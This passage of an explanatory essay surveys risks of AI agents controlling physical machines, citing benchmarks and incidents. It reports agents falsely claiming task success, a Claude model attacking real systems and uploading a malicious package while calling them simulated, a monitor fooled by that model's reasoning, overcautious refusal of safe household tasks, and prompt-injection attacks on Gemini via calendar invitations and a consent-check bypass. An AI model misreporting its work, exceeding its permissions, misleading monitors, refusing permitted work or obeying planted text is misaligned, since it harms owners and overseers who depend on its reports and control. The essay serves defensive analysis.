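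The plate check catches a wider range of errors because it tests whether the plate is clear, regardless of whether the start command was late, repeated or a bad decision by an agent. On the X1 series, a laser sensor would look for a leftover part before every print and ask the user to step in if it found one. The cheaper P1 series has no such sensor, so it would remind the user to clear the plate and wait for confirmation. Users could confirm from the desktop program or a phone app without looking at the plate. Owners could also switch the feature off on both series. Even a perfect plate check would not stop an unwanted print from starting on an empty plate.

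Heater monitoring wouldn't have prevented any of the unexpected prints. A heater that reaches 215 °C because of an hour-old command is working correctly, so the printer has no fault to detect. Monitoring helps if a heater or sensor fails during a print that nobody is watching, and probably nobody is watching an unexpected overnight print.

### Moving on before the machine has finished

Software can be wrong about whether a machine has carried out a command, even when the command arrives on time and runs only once. Suppose a gripper must take hold of a part before a lift raises it. A simple program closes the gripper, waits 0.5 seconds and starts the lift. The grip takes between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds, depending on air pressure and the part. If it takes 0.45 seconds on the day of testing, the program passes every test. But if all times in the range are equally likely, the program fails in 80%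 of cycles, and the lift rises without the part or with the part only half held.

A fixed wait of 0.9 seconds would cover the whole range, but it would slow every cycle and still fail if the part was missing or a valve stuck. It is better to wait until a sensor detects a held part. The lift then starts after 0.65 seconds on average and never before the part is secure, provided the sensor works. The program also needs a time limit, such as 2 seconds, after which it stops and alerts an operator instead of lifting. The sensor has to detect "holding" rather than just "closed", because a gripper that misses the part also closes fully.

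*PLCWorld*, the benchmark of AI-written PLC programs, opens with an example of a gripper failure of this kind. Published in October 2026, it contains 100 tasks in which a program must move equipment or handle parts in a simulated plant. Each task has several variants with different starting positions or response times, for a total of 473 cases. The simulator updates the plant after every PLC cycle, so a program succeeds only if the equipment and parts end up where they should. The researchers asked six models to write three programs for each task.

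Difficulty depends on how much the program has to coordinate. Easy tasks involve one basic function, such as gripping a product. Medium tasks link several functions of one job, and hard tasks combine independent jobs that share equipment or space. When writing programs directly, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of easy cases and 84% of medium ones, but only 24.5% of hard ones, which was still the highest hard-task score among the six models.

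A preliminary check tested whether each program had the right format and used the declared inputs and outputs correctly. Of the GPT-5.5 cases that passed, 37% failed the task or broke a safety rule. In 16 cases the program completed the task but broke a safety rule in the process, so a factory that inspected only finished parts would have counted them as successes. The check was much simpler than formal verification or an engineer's review, so the 37% doesn't measure how well those would work.

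Not all of these failures come from the gripper's mistake. About 83% of GPT-5.5's bad cases included a missed deadline, which can mean that the program moved on too early and left a part behind, or that it waited forever for something. Few of the programs were merely slow, since doubling the time allowed raised GPT-5.5's overall success rate only from 62.7% to 64.0%. The instructions had warned every model that sending an output command doesn't prove the physical action has finished. The warning evidently wasn't enough to make the programs reliable, though the benchmark didn't test the models without it.

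#### A program whose checks shared its mistake

One of the *PLCWorld* programs had to open a gripper to release a part onto a receiver. Input X22 turned on when the receiver had the part, but the program treated it as a sign that the receiver was ready and waited for it before opening the gripper. X22 could turn on only after the gripper opened, so in all three variants the gripper held the part until time ran out.

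The program came from Agents4PLC, a workflow in which a language model writes both the code and the properties that a formal verification tool checks it against. The model wrote the properties from the task description without seeing the code, but it made the same mistake about X22 in both, so the properties were not an independent test. The tool correctly confirmed that the program never opened the gripper before X22 was on. It had no model of the plant and allowed X22 to turn on at any time, so it couldn't detect that the program would wait forever.

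Waiting forever is usually safer than lifting too early, and this program broke no safety rules. But the same kind of agreement between a program and its check could hide a more dangerous error. If a model misreads "gripper closed" as "part held", it may write both a program that lifts on the wrong signal and a check that approves it. A plant simulation, a test on real equipment or a review by someone who knows the sensor would be more likely to expose the error than having the same model reread the program. Across the benchmark, four workflows that added checks and revisions to GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve results.

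*PLCWorld* probably understates what a good development process could achieve now. The models in the main comparison had one attempt at each program, with no tools and no chance to run it and fix the errors, and GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's latest model. But nobody has compared the simulated plants with measurements from physical equipment, and the simulations leave out contact forces and bending, so a program that succeeds in simulation could still drop a real part.

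#### Agents that report success too early

Newer models with cameras and feedback still make the related mistake of declaring a task finished when it isn't. In tests by Bai and colleagues, 82% of the failed attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 and 71% of those by GPT-6 Astra ended with the agent claiming success. The agents could examine the scene first, and the failures were often visible. A missing error report is therefore weak evidence that a robot has done its job, although the percentages cover only failed attempts and don't mean that most claims of success were false.

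Similar results from software suggest that the habit isn't specific to robots. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents that gave an explicit completion signal claimed success in 75.8% of their failures on a set of everyday app tasks. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work across several devices, includes cases where an agent tried to save or send something and declared the task complete without checking that the result had persisted.

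A sensible record keeps commands separate from results. The robot system in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) separately records what the model proposed, what the software sent and what the robot was observed to do. If the next step depends only on the observed action, an agent's mistaken report of success can't trigger it.

### Mistaking a real system for a simulation

An agent can have accurate, recent readings and still conclude that they come from a simulator. The best evidence for this comes from hacking exercises. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic had told the models that their targets were fictional and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

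In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed the outputs from the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. It was able to recognise this evidence, but rarely did so once it had settled on a plan.

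Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. Adding realistic details just before the model committed to the upload raised the share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those details. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original upload in every replay. In 22% of those replays, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

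Reminders also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a message restating the task's limits came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between.

It isn't certain that Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) largely accepted the models' own explanations, but by September the company considered that a mistake. It described the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, and its analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity weakly suggested that the model was less sure than it said. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often Opus 4.7 acted against it,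 while a notice forbidding access cut that rate from about 69% to 23%.

#### What would carry over to machinery

The percentages wouldn't carry over to an agent that adjusts a plant's ventilation. The tested models had instructions to break into something, ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards and had often reached a dead end in the intended exercise, so they had much more reason to explain away a warning. Newer models also did better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in that test.

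An agent could easily mistake a real machine for a simulated one, though. Developers train and test agents largely in simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this inclines its models to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. Good engineering practice also makes real machines look more like simulated ones. Bai and colleagues, for instance, used the same tools and interface definitions for their simulated and real robot arms so that agents could move between them without modification. Simulating a command before a machine runs it is a useful check, but the agent may then see two nearly identical machines, only one of which can hurt someone.

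Suppose an engineer tests an agent on a simulated furnace and then connects it to the real one, but leaves the sentence "this is a test environment" in its instructions. The agent might raise the temperature to the limit to see whether the alarm works, which would be reasonable in a simulator. Unlike the models in Anthropic's exercises, it wouldn't need any bias to make this mistake. Its instructions would be false, and it would have little reason to doubt them because the readings would look much as they did in the simulation.

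A written warning that the furnace is real would help, especially if the software repeated it with every command instead of only at the start of a long session. It is safer not to depend on the agent's judgement at all. An agent under test can have login details and a network connection that reach only the simulator, so it can't move anything real even if it is wrong about where it is. Once it has access to the real furnace, it should follow the same limits whether or not it thinks the furnace is simulated.

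Software that supervises the agent can make the same mistake. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read the models' reasoning as well as their actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's claims that the situation was a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A furnace monitor that sees the commands and temperatures without the agent's explanation would be less likely to treat the heat as simulated.

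## Valid commands with dangerous results

A command can be well formed, arrive on time, run once and do exactly what the user asked for, and still cause harm. The danger comes from something about the machine, the room or the material that neither the user nor the software accounted for. The command can damage the machine and the building around it, or harm people nearby or someone who later uses what the machine made.

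The obvious danger to a machine and its building is fire. Suppose an agent sets a nozzle to 215 °C and the temperature sensor then works loose. The sensor hangs in the air and reads 60 °C, so the controller keeps the heater at full power when it is already too hot. A cap on the setpoint doesn't help, because the setpoint stays at 215 °C. Unless the printer's thermal runaway protection cuts the power, the heater can start a fire even though the agent's command was sensible.

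People nearby are at risk when a machine hits an object its program doesn't account for. Suppose a milling program is correct for the part it cuts, but an operator has moved a clamp 20 mm into the cutter's path to hold a larger block of aluminium. The cutter hits the clamp, and a broken piece can strike someone nearby. Even a formal check of the G-code would miss the problem unless it included the clamp's new position.

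The person who uses a product may never have seen the machine that made it. Suppose a draught cools one layer of a printed bracket too quickly and the next layer bonds to it poorly. The bracket looks fine, holds a shelf for two months and then snaps along that layer. A camera might have shown the misplaced clamp in time, but an ordinary camera cannot show the weak layer once fresh plastic covers it.

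### Recognising a hazard and acting anyway

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang et al., 2026) tests whether models notice hazards that an ordinary instruction doesn't mention. Its benchmark, LBJ-Bench, puts a simulated robot arm at a kitchen table in 91 hazardous scenes and 12 safe control scenes. In one hazardous scene, a cat sits in the path of a microwave door that the robot is told to close. The researchers took the hazards from a UK housing safety guide, an international guide to child safety in products, and home-insurance surveys, keeping 17 types that a robot arm could cause and the simulator could show. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the only right response is to decline.

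Twelve agents built on vision-language models, which take images as well as text, attempted three reworded versions of each hazardous instruction. The researchers also asked each model, without giving it control of the arm, whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. The results for five of the twelve show how far apart the answers and the actions were:

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger when acting | Caused harm when acting | Completed the safe control scenes |
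|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% |

Across all twelve models, agents refused in 27.3% of hazardous attempts, failed in 35.3% and caused harm in 37.4%. GPT-6 Luna labelled nearly every instruction risky and then caused harm in almost two thirds of its attempts. Qwen3-VL caused little harm only because it could barely operate the arm.

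The gap between how well the models answer questions about risk and how safely they act may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Asking about risk prompts a model to look for danger. The researchers also asked only about hazardous scenes, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. Still, the agents' notes suggest that many of them weren't looking for danger when they acted. In 48.7% of the harmful attempts, the notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

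Agents caused harm most often when the danger was visible only in the image, as with the cat or an unexpected clamp. They did so in 49.7% of those attempts, compared with 25.2% when the original instruction was enough to reveal the danger. They also did badly when the harm would come later. When asked to put a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach, or a cleaning product next to food, they complied in 61.1% of attempts and refused in only 6.7%.

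Claude Fable 5.2 had a different weakness. In about two thirds of its harmful attempts, it identified a danger, tried to work around it and caused the harm anyway. In one case it put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby", a precaution against hitting the baby but not against poisoning.

Asking agents to reason before acting made almost no difference. They caused harm in 41.0% of attempts with the reasoning and 39.5% without it. Reminding them that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings helped more, reducing the rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. The standard prompt already stated that the home was real, because without that sentence agents often called the baby a doll and continued with the task.

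Chang and colleagues also tested eight models that output robot movements directly instead of choosing from a list of actions. These models almost never refrained from acting, and their harm rates were mostly low because they failed most tasks. After one of them, π0.5, was trained on harmless demonstrations, the share of safe scenes it completed rose from 19.4% to 38.9%, and its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. A robot that causes little harm because it fails most tasks may therefore cause more as it improves.

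The simulator has no heat, fire or breakage. It counts a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box resting on a lit burner, as harm. In a real kitchen someone might remove the box in time, so the percentages aren't injury rates. Hazards are also far more common in the benchmark than in a home, and none of the scenes involves a printer or milling machine. The results are better evidence that models can overlook a visible hazard than of how often accidents would happen.

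### Intervening before looking

An agent can also do harm by reacting to a danger that isn't there. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang et al., 2026) simulates a house with a robot, cameras and connected devices, and gives agents 20 tasks that begin with an alert or a resident's message. A smoke alarm, for instance, may come from a pan about to ignite, a pan already on fire, someone cooking or a faulty sensor. The agent must leave the stove on if the resident is cooking, but switch it off and call the emergency services if the pan is on fire.

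Six models attempted each task twice. The best, GPT-6 Astra, passed 12 of the 20 tasks each time and scored 61.9% with the five task families weighted equally. Of the 122 failed runs across all models, 42 included an action the task prohibited and 16 missed a required intervention.

Three of the models, Astra, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 and GPT-6 Luna, usually switched off the stove or the water main within one simulated second of the alarm. They sent 40 such commands, 39 of them before taking any picture. Astra had time to look first, because the overheating pan would not have ignited until 170 seconds after the alarm and Astra needed only about 15 seconds to identify the resident who was cooking.

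Switching off the stove first isn't obviously a mistake, though. A spoiled meal is a minor loss compared with a kitchen fire, and many careful people would do the same. ElMallah and colleagues count an unnecessary intervention and a missed emergency equally, so the ratio of 42 to 16 doesn't mean that overreaction did more damage. Some unnecessary interventions are more serious than a spoiled meal, such as a false call to the emergency services, and suddenly closing a valve in an industrial plant can itself cause an accident.

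Gemma 4 31B, by contrast, took no prohibited action in the main comparison, but it made only one of 20 required emergency calls across all its tests in that house. Tests in that house were also a poor guide to its behavior in others. In ten more simulated homes, its success rate was 42.0%, compared with 60.3% for the same mix of tasks in the original house. It switched off the stove while someone was cooking in seven of the eight homes where the researchers ran that task.

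The simulation also paused while the models generated their responses, whereas a real fire would have kept burning. When the researchers replayed the runs with the recorded delays added, only one result changed. But the replay kept every action the same, so it couldn't show how an agent would respond to a fire that had grown during the delay.

### Readings that are safe only one at a time

A loose temperature sensor is hard to spot because no single reading is alarming. A nozzle at 60 °C is normal, and so is a heater at full power while it warms up. The sign of trouble is a heater that has run at full power for several minutes without the temperature rising.

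Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested five models on a similar problem with indoor air. Occupational safety rules combine exposures with a simple sum:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{C_i}{L_i}$$

For each of the $n$ substances, $C_i$ is the measured concentration and $L_i$ is the limit. A total above 1 is a reason for concern even if every substance is below its own limit. In one example, carbon monoxide is at 56 parts per million, four fifths of its limit of 70. Carbon dioxide, fine dust and solvent vapours are also each at about four fifths of their limits, so the four fractions add up to 3.23.

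All five models almost always noticed when a single reading exceeded its limit. When several readings were high but each was within its limit, the models scored between 0 and 0.21 out of 1 for recognising that someone should take precautions. Iqbal concludes that the models gave few or no warnings. That seems too strong for DeepSeek, which scored 0.59 for recommending suitable actions in the same scenarios. The low scores also probably understate what the models recognised, because full credit required both a correct verdict and a reason.

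The tested models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are old, and the 60 scenarios are invented snapshots without noise or changes over time. The sum is meant for substances that affect the body in similar ways, which is doubtful for carbon dioxide and dust, so 3.23 shouldn't be read as three times a dangerous dose. A line of ordinary code can reliably add the fractions or compare a heater's power with its temperature, so neither check needs a language model.

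### When caution makes an agent useless

Telling an agent to be more careful is the easiest remedy, but it can stop the agent from doing ordinary work. In *MADRA*, Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2025) compared several ways of planning household tasks with GPT-4, which is now outdated. Standard planners refused fewer than 10% of unsafe instructions. A prompt that made the model reason about safety raised the refusal rate to 85%, but the model then completed only 32% of safe instructions and refused up to 40% of them.

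Suppose a household gives an agent 1,000 instructions, five of them dangerous. At those rates, the cautious agent would stop about four of the five but could also refuse nearly 400 harmless instructions. The owner would probably switch the caution off within a week, leaving the household without protection against the dangerous ones.

A system can become safer without simply refusing more instructions. Wang and colleagues had several copies of a model debate each instruction while another model scored their arguments. The system refused 92% of unsafe instructions and completed 73% of safe ones. Their own test set pairs near-identical instructions, such as putting a metal or a ceramic bowl in a microwave. Because the wording of these instructions reveals the hazard, the result may not carry over to scenes where only an image shows it.

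Models may also mistake ordinary device records for signs of a problem. ElMallah and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, SmartBench, in which the best model flagged 78% of normal household logs as anomalous. LBJ-Bench allows only a rough estimate of how often current models refuse safe requests. Claude Fable 5.2 left a quarter of the safe scenes unfinished, but some of those may have been failures to operate the arm rather than refusals, so its false refusal rate was at most 25%.

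### Correcting a print layer by layer

Agents can inspect a 3D-printed part as it is being made, as well as accept or refuse the job. In an early example, a 2024 system by Jadhav and colleagues, GPT-4o examined photographs after each layer. When it found a defect, other agents retrieved the relevant settings from the printer, planned a correction and sent it, and a supervising agent checked the new values before the print resumed. This took 15 to 45 seconds per layer.

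To give the agents something to correct, the researchers printed a wrench with 25% less plastic than normal after the first layer. At layer 9, the model detected uneven plastic flow, stray strings and layers coming apart. It raised the flow from 105% to 110% and made the printer pull plastic back into the nozzle faster between moves. It missed a blob of excess plastic, perhaps because the blob looked like stringing. On two other layers, it detected separation before the expert reviewers did.

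The corrected wrench had smoother surfaces and cleaner edges than one printed with the same poor settings and no agents. But the agents could change only the layers still to come. Just before layer 9, the researchers had disturbed the print head's vertical movement by hand. The model detected the misalignment and kept adjusting settings to correct it, but no new setting could properly bond layer 9 after it had been printed. The published instructions also told the model to ignore earlier layers. An expert who looked at a later photograph noted that the separation from layer 9 was "now prominently visible".

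That gap was on the outside of the wrench. If it had been in the middle, the next layers would have covered it, and the photographs would have shown steady improvement. Jadhav and colleagues measured the quality of single layers by the share of the intended area that plastic covered in the image, so a layer can score perfectly without sticking to the layer below.

Later systems measure more, though still mostly at the surface. Margadji and Pattinson (2025), in *Hybrid Reasoning for Perception, Explanation, and Autonomous Action in Manufacturing*, mounted a small camera beside the nozzle and trained a model to estimate how much plastic was coming out. A language model trained on the images alone did this poorly. In one example, it reported 100% flow and good extrusion when the true flow was 300% of normal. With a specialised image network supplying the estimate, the model reported 270%, and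 its average error across the test set fell from about 83 percentage points to 18. This remaining error is still larger than the five-point correction at layer 9 of the wrench, though the model may be more accurate near normal flow.

*Defect Mitigation for Robot Arm-based Additive Manufacturing Utilizing Intelligent Control and IOT* (2025) describes a robot arm that finds holes in the newest layer and fills them before printing the next. The researchers tested it on a plate with 49 holes, each 2 mm wide. The robot may miss holes smaller than about 0.67 mm. It also can't yet distinguish a defect from an intended hole, so it might fill in the screw holes on a bracket.

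### Whether a better-looking part is stronger

*ChunkVLA-AM* (2026), which describes a robot arm that handles finished prints, lists separated layers, pores and incomplete fusion among the defects that robots need to judge from images. All three can lie entirely inside a part, where a photograph can't show them.

Someone has to test a part's strength by loading it until it fails. Pak, Alvarado and Barati Farimani (2026) report in *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization* that, in compression tests of the 2024 system, samples printed with the agents withstood up to five times the peak load of samples printed without them. This is evidence that the corrections did more than improve the surface. But the comparison was with uncorrected parts, and a part five times as strong as a bad one may still be weaker than a normal one. The tests also may not show how well a bracket would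 hold, because compression can press layers together, and brackets often fail when a load pulls the layers apart.

Pak and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 system, have since built an agent that works from strength tests instead of appearance. Their printer fuses nylon powder with a laser. After each build, the researchers stretch and bend standard samples in a testing machine, and the agent, which runs on Claude Fable, uses the results to propose new settings. A person can read the settings and the model's explanation before starting the next build. For two nylon powders, the researchers report reaching properties comparable to the manufacturers' published values within a few rounds.

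Before using the agent, the researchers tuned the printer by hand for another powder. Three batches with the same listed laser energy, overlap and surface temperature had best stiffness values of 1,040, 1,609 and 1,981 megapascals. A fourth reached 2,817, close to the manufacturer's figure of 2,800, but the researchers couldn't reproduce it and excluded it. Other settings may have differed between the batches. Even so, settings that produced a stiff part once are only weak evidence that the next part will be stiff.

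Some agents for metal printing use predictive models to choose settings, which adds another possible source of error. *AgentAM* (2026) points out that earlier studies didn't separate how well an agent uses a validated model from how accurate the model is. An agent could choose the right model, enter the right numbers and report the answer faithfully, and the part could still be full of pores because the model's predictions were inaccurate for that powder.

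Pulling a sample apart also destroys it, so the test indicates the quality of the batch but not whether a particular bracket has a weak layer. For a bracket that someone will rely on, a more informative test would be to hang more than the intended weight from it before it is used, with nobody underneath. An agent can recommend that test and record the result, but a good photograph and a list of corrected settings can't replace it.

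### Mistakes that destroy the equipment

A failed bracket usually wastes some plastic and a few hours, and the agent can print another with different settings. Trial and error depends on a machine that still works after each mistake. In a 2026 test by the security company Forescout, AI-assisted work on an industrial controller permanently disabled the device.

Before giving an agent access to a command, operators should consider what would still work if the command went wrong. A printer given a bad print speed can still accept a better one, but a bad change to its firmware, the software built into the device, may leave it unable to receive a correction. An agent that learns by trial and error should do so on a simulator or a spare device, at least until someone knows which commands the device can recover from.

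In early trials by Jadhav and colleagues, the model sometimes mistook persistent errors for a critical failure and shut the printer down. The researchers then limited it to a list of permitted commands that left out shutdowns, restarts and permanent firmware changes. This restriction was a reasonable way to protect the prints and the hardware, but it also removed the agents' most direct way to stop a printer whose temperature sensor had come loose.

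## Commands planted by outsiders

The agent program Hermes can run a 3D printer and also answer its owner's email, so anyone who emails the owner may be sending text to the program that controls the printer's heater. If that text contains an instruction and the model follows it, a stranger has operated the printer without needing a password, a connection to the owner's network or a flaw in the firmware.

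An outsider can plant a command by putting text in material that an agent will read, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user who gives the agent a legitimate task, the agent that works on it, and an outside source, such as a web page, that supplies information along the way. The source has no right to direct the agent, but its text can still do so. The attacker doesn't have to be online when this happens.

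A planted command can control a device only if the agent reads material that outsiders can write, its model can't reliably tell this material from its owner's instructions, and the agent has authority over an actuator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly notes that nobody can hijack an agent into sending emails if it has no means of sending them.

The model's confusion about which text to obey is the hardest of the three to remove, because the model receives the owner's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as an architectural problem that better standing instructions can't fix. Training models to give more weight to trusted instructions reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The security writer Bruce Schneier similarly argued in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) that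 there are infinitely many possible attacks and that nobody can block them as a class.

A low success rate may be enough for an attacker, because sending the same message to more people takes almost no extra effort. If an attack works on one assistant in a hundred, a thousand messages would reach the devices in about ten homes.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistants using instructions planted in calendar invitations. The researchers tested the attacks on their own accounts and devices. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the invitation, and later in the same conversation it opened the windows of a real flat. Other invitations made it switch on the boiler or the lights. The attacker needed only a laptop, the victim's email address and calendar settings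 that let the invitation in.

Three of the paper's 14 scenarios involve household devices. Most of the others concern data and privacy, such as stealing email subject lines or starting a Zoom call that films the user. The researchers say 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but ten of the 14 they list have those ratings, which is 71%.

Each scenario's impact rating is its worst score for safety, privacy, money or disruption, so it doesn't measure physical danger alone. Opening the windows was rated critical because someone could photograph the resident. Its safety score, which reflects the risk of burglary, was one step lower. The boiler's safety score was moderate, which seems reasonable for a boiler with a working thermostat, but a plug-in heater next to a curtain would deserve a higher score.

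The researchers calculated likelihood as the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. They then estimated the scores again for an assistant with five protections, which included better isolation between its parts and user confirmation for actions that involve outside data:

| Factor | Original assistant | With the five protections |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 |
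| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 |
| Involvement of the user | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 ("very likely") | 1.17 ("unlikely") |

On this estimate, the risk from the windows falls from critical to medium and the risk from the boiler from high to low. Across all 14 scenarios, the remaining risk ranges from very low to medium. But the researchers didn't test this by attacking a protected assistant. They assumed that an attacker would need a cluster of graphics processors, expert knowledge of AI and months of preparation. The result is also close to the upper limit of "unlikely", which is 1.2. One more point on any of the six scores would have left the risk from the windows at high and the risk from the boiler at medium.

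"Likely" here describes how easy an attack is, not how often attacks happen. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* (August 2025) described such attacks as "exceedingly rare".

### Google's fixes and a second attack

Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google on 22 February 2025. Google's response, which the paper reprints, lists stricter checks on links, a content classifier that tries to recognise and filter out planted instructions, and explicit user approval for risky operations such as device control. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that its defences worked. It also called the scenarios "theoretical", although a video shows a boiler switching on in one of them.

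The defences stopped the original technique in every attempt, but a new one soon got past them. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), from SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, describes an attack through ordinary message notifications that restored almost all the earlier effects, including control of windows, boiler and lights. A SafeBreach researcher worked out by trial and error how Google's new check probably decided whether a user had agreed to an action, then got an innocent reply to count as consent to something the user hadn't noticed.

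Trial and error is much cheaper than a cluster of graphics processors. The second attack suggests that the 2025 risk estimate was too optimistic about what an attacker would need, though it doesn't directly refute the estimate, because Google's defences weren't identical to the five protections in the table.

SafeBreach reported the new attack on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved content classifier had stopped it. The details became public only in June 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. Both rounds of fixes therefore relied at least partly on recognising hostile text. Kaspersky, which sells phone security software, warns in *Attacks on Gemini* that new ways around Google's defences could appear.

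### The limits of filtering text

A filter has to recognise an attack by its content, which the attacker chooses. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) describes an assistant that schedules household appliances and checks its inputs against more than 50 text patterns typical of attacks. The assistant rejected the malicious inputs that its developers made up for testing, but this is weak evidence that the filter works, since an outsider can try wording that the developers didn't think of.

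Some attacks don't look like instructions. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tests five styles of planted text on simulated household robots, including one that presents the attacker's goal as an ordinary observation about the room. A filter that looks for suspicious orders has little to detect in such text. The study measures whether the robots comply, but its simulator doesn't model fire or injury, so any physical harm is an inference.

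Factories could face the same problem with technical documents. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) warns that text planted in such documents could make a model falsify the new documents it writes from them, and reports finding no earlier research on the subject. An outsider could also plant a false fact, for example by changing the recommended temperature on a plastic's data sheet from 210 °C to 290 °C. An agent that used this number would be doing what its owner asked, and a filter for hidden instructions would find nothing. Checking the number against a temperature limit for that plastic or a second source would be more useful than a filter.

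Making a model more suspicious can also stop it from obeying its owner. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 17 staged video clips to test whether a home assistant could tell a real need for action from television speech, text on a screen or people talking to each other. The right response was to act in three clips and refrain in the other 14. The researchers estimated that conventional detectors, such as those that listen for a wake word, would have acted in all 17. Eight of the nine AI configurations did not act in any of the three clips that required it, and all nine missed a person who had really fallen.

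The models in that test were fairly small, and three clips are far too few to estimate an error rate. The result still illustrates how overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of such systems, since an assistant that never did anything would have been right in 82% of the clips.

### Separating reading from acting

Dividing the work between two agents avoids the need to recognise an attack. One agent reads email and web pages but has no tools for controlling devices. The other controls the devices and receives only the owner's requests. A planted instruction can still fool the first agent, but it cannot make that agent switch on a device such as a heater.

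The separation has to cover whatever passes between the agents. When Nassi and colleagues attacked Gemini, it already had separate agents for the calendar and the home, and the calendar agent couldn't launch the home agent. But the calendar agent passed its output, including any planted text, to a central model that could launch either one. SafeBreach blames this arrangement for the second attack too, and argues that filters will keep failing while a single model receives both kinds of instruction. A safer calendar agent would pass on only fixed fields, such as a meeting's start and end times, and leave out its title.

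Strict separation makes an assistant less convenient. For example, an owner may want it to use their calendar to warm the house before their last meeting ends. If only meeting times pass from the calendar to the device controls, an attacker who plants a fake meeting could shift the heating by a few hours but couldn't open a window.

Nassi and colleagues also propose running a request twice, once with the outside material and once without it, and asking the user to confirm if the resulting actions differ. The heating request would trigger that question even if the calendar contained no planted commands. The comparison finds any case in which an outsider's text may have changed what the machine does, whether or not it was an attack, and the owner's opinion matters most in those cases.

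Asking the user again before a risky device moves works similarly. The device's next action triggers the question, so it appears even if the planted text looked harmless. The second Gemini attack shows that the question shouldn't appear in the assistant's conversation, where planted text can influence both what the assistant asks and what counts as a yes. It would be safer for separate software to show the actual command, such as "open the bedroom window", and accept only a press of its own button.

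Owners can take some precautions themselves. Kaspersky points out that Android users can block Gemini from reading notifications and still control it by voice. That closes the route SafeBreach used, but commands can still arrive through email and calendar invitations unless the owner disconnects those too.

#### Restricting a smart-home agent

Limiting an agent's tools reduces the damage if a planted instruction gets through. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) did this with agents connected to Home Assistant. They wrote the agents' tools themselves, left out access to the operating system and network configuration, and issued a temporary access token that the owner could revoke at any time. When they asked an agent for information from the parts they had excluded, it tried to get it with its other tools and failed.

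The researchers didn't test any planted instructions, so their study can't show how well these restrictions work against an attacker. "Resilience" in the title refers to coping with failures such as power cuts and offline devices. They compared six models on requests involving several devices, and the best result was 89.9% on a score that penalises both missed and wrong commands. On 25 failure cases, the best was 48.6%. They also compared ways of prompting and organising an agent, but no defences against attack.

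The researchers also gave their agents more authority in one respect than an ordinary Home Assistant setup would. They bypassed the program's interface for language models, which covers only the devices an owner has exposed, because it excluded administrative tasks. An attacker could still have misused anything the token allowed. The researchers limited that risk by connecting only dummy devices and some ordinary ones, such as a smart light. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026) also argues that defences inside the model aren't enough for connected devices, and that other software must restrict what the devices can be told to do.

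### Attackers who use their own AI

An outsider can also use AI to attack a machine directly, even if its owner has never installed an agent. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026), a US government advisory from the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, warns that attackers are using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States. Their main targets are poorly protected controllers that anyone can reach from the internet, in sectors such as manufacturing, energy, water and chemicals.

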